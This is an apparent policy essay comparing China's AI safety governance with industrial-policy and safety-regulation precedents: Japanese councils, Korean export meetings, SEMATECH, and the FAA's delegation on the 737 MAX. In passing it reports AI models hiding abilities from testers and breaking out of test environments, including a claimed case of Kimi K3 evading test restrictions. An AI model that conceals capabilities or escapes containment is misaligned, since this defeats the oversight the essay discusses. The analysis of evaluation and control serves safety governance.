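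The listed risks include bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. Political content matters at least as much. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations with developers and people close to the regulators at a Shanghai conference in July. It found that the authorities still focused mainly on controlling information and paid comparatively little attention to chemical and biological misuse.

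A chatbot capable of explaining how to make a poison can still do well on the filing test by refusing to answer. AISI tests models with weakened safeguards to find out whether they have that capability.

A 90% pass mark also makes more sense for offensive remarks than for weapons. If a model answered a question dangerously one time in ten, someone who asked it ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

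The filing system also misses much of what developers do. ChinaTalk notes that the registry generally doesn't show updates to a filed model, and that the system doesn't cover companies' internal use of models, military research or operations overseas. An accident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face would have started outside the system's coverage.

Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The framework describes models that hide their abilities from testers, and others that break out of a test environment and attack real systems. It warns that self-improving AI could develop in ways people can't predict or control. It also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

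The framework isn't binding, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous edition might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Some rules on AI agents have already followed. In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the state economic planner issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It tells developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard includes tests for loss of control, it would do more than the current filing system.

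It is hard to tell how much of this reflects concern among China's top leaders. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials often use it to mean political stability. In July, President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control" (失控), apparently for the first time. But DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* finds it unclear whether China's leaders use the phrase in the same sense as foreign AI safety researchers.

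### Who writes the standards?

The standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC. Its filing standard lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Several of these companies helped write a test their own models have to pass. In the EU, companies commented on the Code of Practice, but independent experts wrote it.

Companies don't run the process, though. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists four vice-chairs, all from state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

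Officials will change a rule when industry finds it impractical, but they hold firm on some points. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. The agencies dropped or narrowed several requirements that companies would have found hard to implement but tightened protections for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). This looks like what Evans meant by embedded autonomy. In no comparable public case have officials had to choose between supporting a company's plans and preventing a severe risk.

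To make that choice well, they would need technical knowledge that doesn't come from the company. Shanghai AI Laboratory could provide much of it. The laboratory trains its own large models, so its staff understand problems that are hard to see from outside, such as how safety training changes what a model can do. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on other developers' models. Graylin and colleagues call the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models.

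They also point out the laboratory's conflicts of interest. It develops models, does commercial work and receives government support, so it may have to judge its competitors. There is little public evidence that it can legally demand an unreleased model from a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether the CAC accepts a filing. Zhou's two jobs make the laboratory more influential, but they also put the head of one developer in charge of the group writing standards for all developers.

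The industry ministry has its own experts at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A developer that expects a poor result can therefore choose not to register.

State researchers publish some unflattering findings. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

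### An alliance and a network

The industry ministry also has close ties to the AI Industry Alliance, a group of companies and research institutes. A former vice-minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a serving ministry official and CAICT's president attended its February 2026 plenary meeting, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The American companies' Frontier Model Forum has no such link to a ministry.

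By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had endorsed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). To the analyst Scott Singer, the commitments showed "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and American developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which quotes Singer, is more sceptical, on the grounds that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The commitments may matter more than the American pledges of 2023 if the ministry presses companies to keep them, but no public record shows how well each company has kept them.

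Chinese delegates usually represent the country's AI safety research abroad through the China AI Safety and Development Association. Universities, state institutes and Shanghai AI Laboratory launched it in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, though it is a network of its members. In July 2026 it brought together more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to discuss evaluating frontier models and recognising each other's standards (Tsinghua University Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). The association can put foreign evaluators in touch with the right Chinese scientists, but it has no known role in approving models.

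### Strong authority, uneven capacity

Authority is the strongest of the five parts of China's public capacity. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules. No American agency has a standing power like this, and companies can challenge the EU's powers more easily in court.

Chinese officials have less access to frontier models than their authority over companies suggests. They can test open-weight models and any service that a company wants to offer the public, but there is no public evidence that they routinely examine the strongest models while companies use them internally. If officials knew such a model existed, they could probably get access by asking.

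Expertise is spread across Shanghai AI Laboratory, universities in Beijing, CAICT and state security bodies. Graylin and colleagues consider this a sensible division of labour, with Shanghai building the tests and Beijing working out which risks to test for. The drawback is that no single body clearly has the job of saying whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

The same dispersal means China has no single budget to compare with AISI's £66 million. American export controls have made computing power scarce, and several developers told Graylin that this leaves them less for safety testing. The developers want the chips and would say this in any case, but an evaluator that needs long, expensive test runs does compete for the same machines.

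Independence is the weakest part. Besides the laboratory's conflicts, central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Officials who delay a model may therefore reduce the value of the state's investment. China also has no opposition party or independent court that could easily force them to explain a decision.

### Easier to coordinate, or easier to ignore?

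On an optimistic reading, China can coordinate on safety more easily because its officials have long guided industry, as officials in postwar Japan and South Korea did. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials can influence a developer through filings, government purchasing, standards and the supply of computing power, so they rarely need to issue an order. If they decided that every frontier developer should test for biological risks before release, they could probably arrange it in months, which is less time than Congress has spent debating its bills.

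But The Cairo Review also describes a "paradox of control". If officials press the company too hard, its best researchers may leave and it may fall behind, so the state would lose what it wanted to control.

The pessimistic reading concerns the motives of the local offices that receive filings, because they work in cities whose leaders want more models filed. Regional leaders answer for jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues. Lawfare reports that Chinese cities compete for AI developers with subsidies and vouchers for computing power. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises the city's 200-plus filed models as an economic success.

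I find the pessimistic reading more persuasive on severe risks, though the delays of 2023 show that officials will hold up commercially valuable products when they care enough. They had a strong reason to care about political content, because a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions threatens social stability immediately. But a model that might help someone make a weapon doesn't hurt an official's record until somebody uses it that way. The new attention to agents and loss of control could change this, particularly if Beijing started judging local leaders on how they handle those risks.

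### What outsiders can't see

In its notices, the CAC reports how many filings were completed but not how many were rejected or withdrawn, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped a model because of a biological or cyber risk.

Private requests from Chinese officials are even harder to trace. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reported that the model was nearly as good at hacking as American ones (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai may have decided on the delay alone, or an official may have asked for it. In the United States, the press reported the White House's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 almost as soon as it was made.

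Company statements are not a reliable guide either. In July, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. That month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials had met with large technology companies and discussed restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. By late October China had new AI export controls, though Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that they would not end open-weight releases.

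Much of the public evidence about dangerous abilities in Chinese models therefore comes from foreign testers. In August, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of its test environment during a British test. If this had happened in a Chinese laboratory, the public might never have heard about it.

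## Industrial policy: councils in Japan and South Korea, and the SEMATECH consortium

Like China's officials today, officials in Japan and South Korea guided private companies with cheap finance, standing committees and informal requests. They did so for decades after the Second World War, while both countries grew rich. They talked to companies constantly but could still say no to them.

### Embedded autonomy

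In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Evans tried to explain why this kind of closeness helps some countries and harms others. He compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s, and interviewed dozens of officials as well as company executives.

Evans calls officials autonomous when they can pursue their ministry's goals instead of their own or a company's. That depends on how the ministry hires and promotes people. If it recruits selectively on merit and offers a rewarding long career, its officials have more to gain from serving it well than from selling favours. He calls officials embedded if they also have regular, organised contact with business, in which both sides keep renegotiating goals and policies.

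Officials need contacts with companies to know what the companies can do and to be able to rely on them to carry out a plan. They also need autonomy to get companies to act against their immediate interests. For example, every steelmaker might benefit from a bigger port but want the others to pay for it. An official who depends on one of the steelmakers for a future job will find it difficult to make them all contribute.

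South Korea came closest to having both halves. Zaire had neither, and according to Princeton University Press's summary of the book, its state took wealth ruthlessly and provided nothing of value in return. Brazil and India were in between. Their officials spent much of their limited time on restrictive rules and state-owned computer makers, while South Korea's officials prodded and supported private firms that already had industrial experience. Brazil, India and South Korea all developed real computer industries, but South Korea's was the largest and strongest. By the late 1980s its conglomerates were competing with the world's leading makers of memory chips.

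Evans also found that success weakens the arrangement. Once local firms were strong enough to attract foreign partners such as IBM, they needed the state's protection less and had less reason to do what it wanted, as is already the case with frontier AI developers.

### How a Japanese council settled the price of coal

A deliberation council is a standing body in which officials, firms and outside experts discuss a policy before the government adopts it. In *Government-Firm Relationship in Postwar Japan*, Okazaki (2000) reconstructs how one such council worked in 1949 and 1950.

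Japan wanted to export machinery because it expected other Asian countries to catch up with its textile makers. But its steel was expensive, which made its machines too expensive. Steel was expensive partly because coal and iron ore were, and ore was expensive partly because of the cost of the ships that carried it, which were made of steel. The mills were also too small to be efficient, because machinery makers bought so little from them. A steelmaker that built a modern mill might lose money unless the coal mines modernised too, so no company could solve the problem alone.

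In 1949 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up the Council for Industrial Rationalization. Of its 118 members, 48 came from industrial companies, 30 from industry associations and 18 from the bureaucracy. Four were academics, and none represented a trade union. The council had 29 branches for particular industries and a Coordination Branch to reconcile their conclusions.

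The Iron and Steel Branch calculated that coking coal would have to cost less than ¥2,800 a ton for Japanese steel to compete, assuming that the steelmakers also invested in better equipment. The Coal Branch expected new investment to cut the cost of mining by 18%, which would still leave the price of coal at ¥3,700 a ton.

The Coordination Branch then looked for ways to close the ¥900 gap. It found that steelmakers could afford ¥3,200–3,300 if they concentrated production in their more efficient plants and burned some oil as well as coal. The mines could sell at that price if they concentrated production in the more efficient pits and paid less interest on loans from a public bank. The Cabinet adopted this conclusion in August 1950. The midpoint of the agreed range is exactly halfway between the two branches' figures, so the range probably reflected bargaining as well as engineering.

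To take part, companies had to reveal what their products cost to make and how much new equipment would save. Coal companies had a reason to exaggerate their costs, because the government might lend them money. But the steelmakers wanted cheap coal and knew enough about fuel to challenge inflated figures. Officials could learn a good deal by listening to the two industries argue, even if they were not experts in either. The transport ministry provided a further check by separately calculating what shipbuilders could afford to pay for steel plate. Its figure was close to the price the Iron and Steel Branch expected.

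MITI could offer companies cheaper public loans and a commitment from the Cabinet. The commitment gave steelmakers some confidence that the mines would invest too. MITI could also withhold things companies needed. In the early 1950s, when it wanted textile companies to cut output, it let about ten of them know that if they refused, they might not get foreign currency for the next month's raw cotton. Because MITI had only given advice, the companies had little to challenge in court.

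Investment in the metal industry rose from ¥1.9 billion in 1949 to ¥61.5 billion in 1950, and stayed at roughly ¥40 billion or more a year until 1955. Okazaki acknowledges that the Korean War accounts for part of the 1950 jump, so the figures don't show how much the council contributed.

Later in the 1950s, officials and industry associations solved a similar problem with ships. Steelmakers wanted 15 large ore carriers. Shipping companies hesitated to build them because ships designed for ore are of little use for anything else, and the steelmakers could have forced down freight charges once the ships were built. The steelmakers set up a company that shared the ships and the risk with the shipping companies.

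### Why the councils stopped working

By 1970 MITI dealt with 528 industry associations. The Industrial Structure Council, which had replaced the earlier council in 1964, had 505 members. Of these, 287 came from companies and industry associations, and still none came from trade unions.

Okazaki thinks the system worked in the 1950s and 1960s because the industries' interests were complementary. Cheaper coal helped steelmakers, and cheaper steel helped shipbuilders. Each industry had its own ministry bureau, which knew the industry well and argued for its interests. No central office was strong enough to overrule the bureaus, but this was rarely necessary while most projects benefited several industries at once.

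Computing and telecommunications brought this to an end in the 1980s. MITI was responsible for computers and the postal ministry for telecommunications, so both claimed the new business of connecting computers. In 1984 they drafted almost identical laws but could not agree, and neither law passed. The postal ministry then took more than ten years to decide how to break up NTT, the former telephone monopoly, because its advisory council had to reconcile the existing companies' interests. In 1997 a fast leased line in Tokyo cost 4.7 times as much as one in New York. The following year, connections were so expensive that the chemical company Kao gave up a plan to control all its Japanese plants remotely.

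A council of established industries doesn't represent companies that don't exist yet, and its members can delay changes that would hurt them. The delay did little harm when declining industries were easy to bypass, as when Japan replaced its own coal with imported oil. It did much more harm when the protected companies owned the telephone network that everyone else needed.

MITI's judgement was also flawed. Okazaki (2017) finds that industrial policy helped Japan become rich, but partly because others constrained and corrected the ministry when it tried to intervene too much. In the early 1960s, for example, MITI wanted a law to help it concentrate car production in a few companies. Parliament never passed it, and Honda, then a motorcycle maker, started making cars.

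### South Korea's monthly export meetings

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, took power in a coup in 1961 and ran a more personal system. From 1965 he chaired a monthly export promotion meeting of ministers, officials and business leaders, which continued for 15 years.

Before each year, officials asked firms how much they expected to export and added up the forecasts to set a national target, according to the Korean development archive K-Developedia. At the monthly meetings, they compared actual exports with the target, identified what was holding companies back and looked for solutions. If a sector had fallen short, Park asked why. The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity* describes ministers and businessmen sitting in nervous silence after such a question. The government also held a monthly meeting on the whole economy, which KDI School's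 *Policy Implementation and Governance during the Era of the High Economic Growth* (2014) examines alongside the export meetings.

Between 1966 and 1972, South Korean exporters could take out export loans at interest rates up to 17 percentage points below the general rate. If a firm ignored the government's wishes, its bank might refuse to renew its loans, or tax inspectors might examine its accounts.

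The economist Alice Amsden made this exchange central to her explanation of South Korea's growth. In her 1989 book *Asia's Next Giant*, she argues that many governments subsidised industry, but that South Korea's demanded strict performance standards in return. Turkey and India mostly gave subsidies without such standards. She thinks the standards let South Korea spend less on subsidies and protection than other countries and get more from them.

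Exports were a good thing to measure because customs officers could count them, and a company could exaggerate the quality of its factory to officials more easily than it could make foreigners buy the products. But firms had a reason to forecast low, since Park would hold them to the total. They could also sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from customers at home, where import restrictions protected them from competition.

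The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) points out that every state that industrialised this way disciplined labour, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were unusual in also disciplining business. Park could threaten a conglomerate's credit partly because neither voters nor independent courts could easily stop him.

### Did the policies cause the growth?

South Korea's exports rose from 0.7% of national income in 1959 to nearly 10% a decade later and 20% by the early 1970s. The growth began before the meetings did, so they can't have started it, though they may have helped sustain it. *Korea's Rapid Export Expansion in the 1960s* (Yoo 2017) dates the growth to 1961 and finds that the best explanation is a reform of the foreign exchange system in February of that year. *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* emphasises American pressure. The United States withheld aid to make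 South Korea devalue its currency, which makes exports cheaper for foreigners, and the government did not firmly commit itself to exporting until 1964.

Economists have better evidence about South Korea's drive to build heavy industry from 1973 to 1979. The government favoured steel, shipbuilding, chemicals, machinery, electronics and non-ferrous metals with cheap loans and protection from imports. Because it favoured only some industries, and largely stopped after Park's assassination in 1979, researchers can compare those industries with the rest before, during and after the drive.

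*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Nathan Lane, 2025) found that the industries South Korea targeted expanded more than other manufacturing and became better at exporting. Companies that bought their products also benefited, and the gains lasted after the support ended. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko) compared individual firms and found that those that received subsidies were still larger than the others 30 years later.

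Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (2021). Output and output per worker grew faster in the targeted industries and regions, and individual plants became more productive. But too much of the money and labour went to the wrong plants, so the targeted industries as a whole became no more productive in their combined use of labour and capital, relative to other industries.

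These findings are compatible. The government could make industries grow, and some of that growth lasted, but it was worse at picking the plants that would use the money best. Linking subsidies to exports would have corrected some of its mistakes, but only after a factory had been running long enough to export.

### Two Japanese computing projects

Japan's chip project of 1976–80 and its Fifth Generation project of 1982–92 show that companies are much easier to coordinate when they all know what they are trying to build.

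In the mid-1970s Japanese companies feared that IBM would soon sell computers with far denser chips than they could make. MITI brought together five rivals, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, to develop very-large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI). The government paid roughly 40% of the project's cost of about ¥70 billion. About 100 researchers from the companies and a state laboratory worked together on problems that all five shared, such as drawing finer circuit lines and making better silicon. The companies did the work closest to their own products in their own laboratories.

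The Japanese companies in the project didn't know exactly how to make the new chips, but they knew they needed more memory on each chip and fewer defects. In the early 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. They had also invested heavily on their own, so the project wasn't the only reason for their success, but people in both countries thought it had made a great difference.

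The Fifth Generation project had a much vaguer goal. MITI wanted computers that could reason and understand ordinary language, which nobody knew how to build. The project's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They designed special computers to process many such rules at once. The government spent more than ¥50 billion over ten years.

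The researchers built working machines but found few customers. Ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy an unusual computer that needed unusual software. MITI eventually gave the software away. American and European researchers had made similar bets on logic and hand-written rules, so MITI's judgment wasn't particularly poor. But it had committed itself to one approach for a decade, and it had no leading foreign company's product to judge that approach against.

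### SEMATECH: when the companies were the experts

SEMATECH is the closest of these cases to frontier AI because American chipmakers knew far more about making chips than any official did. They asked the government for help because Japanese companies were beating them.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American factories got 80–90% of their silicon wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese factories got 98%. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant produced two to three times as many wafers in the same time. American companies were good at designing chips but had neglected manufacturing.

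American antitrust law had discouraged competitors from doing research together. Congress relaxed it in 1984, partly because of the success of Japan's VLSI project, according to *SEMATECH* by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Three years later the chipmakers founded SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". The Pentagon agreed to help because it didn't want to depend on foreign chips for its weapons.

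SEMATECH's 14 early members included IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The minimum was hard on small firms, since a company with chip sales of $20 million had to pay 5% of them. The federal government matched these dues with up to $100 million, giving a budget of about $200 million. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and foreign-owned companies could not join.

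### Who ran it

CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* explains that representatives of SEMATECH's member companies filled its board, apart from one non-voting member from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Congress limited the Pentagon's ability to change the research programme. The government funded SEMATECH through grants, which, unlike a normal defence contract, didn't tie it to fixed technical targets.

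That left officials with less power than Park had over a Korean exporter, but they could still see what SEMATECH was doing. DARPA staff who understood the research attended the management and technical meetings and gave their views. SEMATECH had to write a yearly plan in consultation with the government, and federal auditors examined it every year.

About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from member companies, who spent between 6 and 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas. They brought their companies' best practices and took the results home, where colleagues trusted them enough to use what they had learned. Some also brought pet projects from their employers that had little to do with SEMATECH's plans, so the consortium set up an investment council to decide which projects to fund. The system depended on companies sending good people, and SEMATECH's chief executives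 had to cajole companies into doing so. Small firms found it especially hard to spare their best engineers.

SEMATECH also ran "blind benchmarking", in which members submitted about 50 measures of their performance and could each recognise only their own figures in the results. This let a company disclose a weakness without its competitors knowing whose it was. One company discovered that it paid more for electricity than any other member, and used the figures to negotiate a lower price. Others learned how far they had fallen behind.

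### A change of purpose

SEMATECH started slowly. It planned two production lines using memory chip technology from IBM and AT&T, but its members disagreed about the purpose of the lines. Some expected next-generation technology, while others wanted research on manufacturing. The members also discovered that they couldn't improve manufacturing much without running a factory at full volume.

American makers of chipmaking equipment, many of them small firms with a single product, were losing ground to Japanese competitors. SEMATECH therefore changed its main purpose from research for chipmakers to helping their suppliers build better machines. In 1989, less than $30 million of its budget went to projects with equipment makers. By 1991, the figure was about $130 million out of $233 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

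DARPA had some doubts about giving up longer-term research, but it didn't stop the change. A rigid contract might have kept SEMATECH working on a plan that its members knew was wrong. Flexibility also had drawbacks. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced manufacturing processes to handing cash to equipment companies. SEMATECH put $75 million into the equipment maker GCA, one of its biggest investments, but GCA closed.

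Federal auditors at the GAO (*Federal Research*, 1992) thought SEMATECH had worked well because its members led it and their senior executives took an active part. They were unsure whether other industries could repeat its success.

### What happened to research spending?

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending. They reasoned that spending should have risen if SEMATECH persuaded members to do more of the research that benefits the whole industry, which each company would rather leave to its competitors. Spending should have fallen if SEMATECH let members do shared work once instead of repeating it.

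Suppose 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, for a total of $140 million. If SEMATECH instead tests it once for $10 million and the government pays half, the companies spend $5 million between them and learn just as much.

The economists collected the accounts of 71 American firms classed as chip companies, including six SEMATECH members, for as many years as they could between 1970 and 1993. For each firm and year, they divided research spending, including SEMATECH dues, by sales. They then estimated how membership changed this ratio, controlling for the firm's ratio in the previous year, its age, lasting differences between firms, and industry-wide conditions in each year.

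Members spent 10.5% of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards. Other firms' share rose from 7.4% to 11.3%, an increase three percentage points larger than members'. Part of that difference arose because new firms that spent heavily on research had entered the industry. After the adjustments, membership appeared to reduce research spending by between 1% and 1.8% of sales. Irwin and Klenow applied a typical figure of 1.4% to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and estimated a reduction of about $300 million a year.

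They concluded that SEMATECH had mainly reduced duplicated research. They thought this made it efficient but weakened the case for a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research should be willing to pay for it themselves.

The $300 million estimate is much less certain than it looks. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the results. They found that the published table had swapped two sets of estimates, and that 12 of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making or designing chips. The estimated effect on research as a share of sales was almost zero when they weighted every observation equally, and about 1.5 percentage points when they gave large firms more weight. The estimates remained unstable after they added 46 firms and five more years of data.

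Flamm and Wang think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, but they reject the conclusion about subsidies. Sharing the early stages of research can make a company's next project cheap enough to be worth doing, so cooperation can also lead to more research. And an invention can be worth more to society than its inventor can charge for it, even if no competitor copies it.

The best evidence cited for SEMATECH's usefulness is that its members paid more after federal funding ended, by mutual agreement, in 1996. SEMATECH also began to admit foreign companies. The payments show that the companies thought it was worth the money, but they don't show that taxpayers got a good return on the roughly $850 million they had contributed.

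American chipmakers regained market share from Japan, and Moore thought SEMATECH had played a part. But the dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and Japan had signed a trade agreement that limited competition. The market was also moving from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Any of these might have mattered more than the consortium.

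SEMATECH's members and the government both wanted better American chips. The government never asked members to reveal reasons to delay their own products, but a testing institute may have to ask this of an AI developer.

### What Japan and South Korea have kept

Japan still makes much of its industrial policy through councils. METI, the economy ministry that succeeded MITI, continues to consult one under the law that established the ministry, according to its *Industrial Structure Council* page.

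Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside an information technology agency that the economy ministry oversees. The institute brings several ministries together, which might help avoid the kind of quarrel that held back telecommunications in the 1980s. It publishes guides to evaluating AI systems and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses). Like Britain's AISI, it depends on companies' cooperation.

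Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 still relies on guidance. Under the act, the prime minister heads a new AI headquarters, and the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies responsible, but the act contains no fines. MITI also preferred advice to orders, but textile companies listened because it controlled their supply of foreign currency. The act gives officials nothing comparable to withhold from an American developer.

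South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory that helped build the computer and telecommunications industries Evans studied. More than 20 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with the institute. Its location at ETRI puts it near experienced engineers, though ETRI's main job has always been to help Korean industry grow.

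South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is stricter than Japan's law. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the science ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. But the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), too little to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. The government also promised companies at least a year without fines.

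South Korea still ties government support to performance, and now does so for building AI models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to develop Korean foundation models, offered them scarce computing power and data, and said it would regularly drop the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped two, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver's team lost its place partly because the ministry judged that its model relied too much on foreign components. Whether a model is sufficiently Korean is harder to measure than exports, the standard used under Park.

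## Aircraft and nuclear power: regulators that rely on the industry's experts

A safety regulator has to judge the product itself, unlike officials in Park's South Korea, who could count a shipyard's exports without knowing how to build a ship. In aviation and nuclear power, the companies know the product best. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with this by letting aircraft makers' employees do most of its checking. American nuclear operators inspect each other, and a government regulator also inspects them.

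### How the FAA delegates

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each new design, a production certificate for its factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. Between the 1920s and the 1940s, regulators began letting designated individuals do some of the checks, and they later extended this to whole organisations, according to the FAA (2023). In 2003, Congress told the FAA to develop a way of certifying design organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*. The current program dates from 2005.

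Under this program, a company sets up a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. These designees decide, for example, whether a test shows that a part meets a safety rule. Boeing had about 1,500 of them when it developed the 737 MAX. Legally, they acted for the FAA, but Boeing chose, paid and supervised them.

The FAA delegates because it has far fewer engineers than the industry, and because a manufacturer's staff know its planes better than any outsider. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers. That is one engineer for every 62 designees.

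In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. Most certification activities could be familiar and low-risk, so a high percentage isn't necessarily alarming.

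The FAA didn't keep to this plan on the MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes, but then delegated those too.

### What the software did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

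On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had switched off the power. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

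### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

The House committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating and received about 600,000 pages of records. The table lists their main findings about what Boeing employees knew or did before the first crash. The entry on what the FAA's flight-test staff knew comes from Courthouse News's summary of a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

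| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing passed this on |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training; a designee agreed | The committee found no evidence that the designee passed this on |
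| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speeds | Flight-test staff knew; certification engineers did not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a designee worried about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | The designee did not report the concern |
| August 2017 | Staff found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes | Boeing did not acknowledge the problem until after the first crash |

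The simulator result mattered because FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. Boeing cited the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four designees knew about it. The law didn't require those designees to tell the FAA.

Within hours of approving the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing that Boeing had just changed the system. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

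Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision about training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on sales to Southwest alone.

### Expertise, information or pressure?

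A lack of expertise is the weakest of the three explanations, although the FAA office was short of experienced people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new to the work. But the reviewers thought that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details of MCAS, which they didn't. Boeing also had people with the necessary expertise. In 2015, one designee there asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead the system, which is what happened in both crashes.

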